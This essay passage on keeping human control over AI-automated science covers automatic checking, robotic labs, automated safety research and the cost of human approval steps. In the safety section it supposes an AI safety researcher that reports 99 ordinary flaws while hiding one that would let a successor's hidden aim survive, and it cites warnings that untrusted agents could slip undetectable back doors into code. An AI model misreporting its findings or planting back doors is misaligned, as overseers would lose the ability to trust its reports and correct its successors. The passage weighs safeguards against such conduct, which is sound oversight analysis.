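This approach covers the promised advances in mathematics and computing fairly well. It also covers useful steps in biology, such as AlphaFold's prediction of protein structures. It leaves out most of what Amodei forecast for medicine, because nobody can write a program that checks whether a theory of Alzheimer's disease is correct or whether a treatment is worth its side effects. *DiscoveryAgent* similarly argues that no single number can fully represent the value of scientific research.

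Robotic laboratories could extend automatic checking to more of chemistry and biology. A robot can add a compound to cancer cells and measure how many die, without waiting for a person. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI scientists that form hypotheses, test them in such laboratories and start again with the results. ARIA sees only early signs of progress so far. These systems could also act on the physical world to some extent, which a sealed mathematics program cannot do, so someone would have to control which materials they could use.

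AI research is a problem for this approach because it is among the easiest sciences to score automatically. AlphaEvolve improved Gemini's training code in much the same way as it improved matrix multiplication. A rule that let AI work freely wherever a computer can check the results would therefore allow a lot of AI research. A company that wanted to avoid speeding up AI would have to exclude AI research by name and deny the system access to its training code.

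### Automated safety research first

Supporters of automated safety research expect AI to speed up AI research whether or not anyone wants it to. They argue that safety work will fall further behind if it stays at human speed, so companies should assign their best automated researchers to safety first. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that this requires more technical work. Some researchers hope that AI systems will find ways to align AI that people have missed.

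Automation already helps with one kind of safety research, the search for failures. Anthropic's automated red-teaming found more ways around its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons than outside bounty hunters had. People can confirm a workaround by repeating the attack, so they don't need to trust the system that found it.

They can't rule out other attacks in the same way. Suppose a model's successor has 100 flaws, 99 of them ordinary and one that would let a hidden aim survive. A dishonest safety researcher could report the 99 ordinary flaws and leave out the other one. Its 99 percent success rate would look excellent, but the successor would still be dangerous.

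Bengio objects to automated safety research by untrusted agents for this reason. In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues warn that such an agent could trick people into building something that served the agent's own goals, for example by proposing code with back doors they couldn't detect. In the April interview, he called it absurd to race toward having today's untrustworthy models design their successors. He would rather use a Scientist AI, which would have no reason to deceive anyone.

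That answer depends on a Scientist AI being ready in time. In his September essay for OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If he is right, companies will probably have powerful automated researchers before anyone has tested Bengio's design at a comparable scale.

A company could get much of the benefit while limiting the tasks it assigned to AI agents. It could let them look for failures, attack safeguards and repeat earlier experiments, all tasks whose results people can check, but keep them from writing a successor's training code or making the final judgement that the successor is safe. These limits would reduce the risk of sabotage, but people would have to answer the hardest safety question, whether a very capable model has hidden aims, mostly by themselves.

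It also isn't clear that safety research needs less autonomy than other AI research. An agent that studies how frontier models misbehave needs access to those models, a lot of computing power and the freedom to try things its developers hadn't thought of. A company that puts safety first changes what it uses the agent's autonomy for, but it reduces that autonomy only if it also restricts the agent's tasks.

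### When human approval costs little

Amodei's reasons for limiting his medical forecast suggest that people could stay in charge of medicine without slowing it much. He expected at most about a tenfold speed-up because experiments, clinical trials and regulation all take time. If a project spends most of its time waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, a few more days for human approval would add little to the total.

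Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop. Four of those years are research that AI can do 50 times as fast, and the other six are experiments, trials and regulatory review that it can't speed up. AI shortens the four years to about a month, so the project takes about six years and one month. If people must also approve 20 decisions, and each waits three days, the project takes another 60 days, which is less than 3 percent longer.

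The same 20 approvals would slow AI research far more. A generation of models that would otherwise take four weeks would take more than twelve.

Waiting for approval adds little time when each step of the research takes much longer than the wait. To keep the added time to 5 percent or less, a step must last at least 20 times as long as the wait, or 60 days for a three-day wait.

| Step | Time without approval | Extra time from one three-day wait |
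|---|---|---|
| Test of a small neural network | 1 hour | 7,200% |
| Fast generation of AI models | 4 weeks | 11% |
| Animal study | 6 months | 1.7% |
| Clinical trial | 3 years | 0.3% |

Even these small delays may be avoidable. Reviewers have time during a six-month animal study to decide what should happen after each likely result, so the next step can begin at once. A one-hour test of a neural network is too short for that. In mathematics, where steps are also quick, a proof assistant can do much of the checking.

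Approval would add proportionally more time if AI also shortened the experiments and trials. If AI compressed the whole ten-year project into one year, as a tenfold speed-up might suggest, the same 60 days would add 16 percent to the project's length. The speed-up would fall from 10-fold to about 8.6-fold, so patients would still get most of the benefit.

A tenfold speed-up could also come from running ten times as many projects at the usual pace. Approval would then delay each project very little, but about ten times as many reviewers who understood the biology would be needed.
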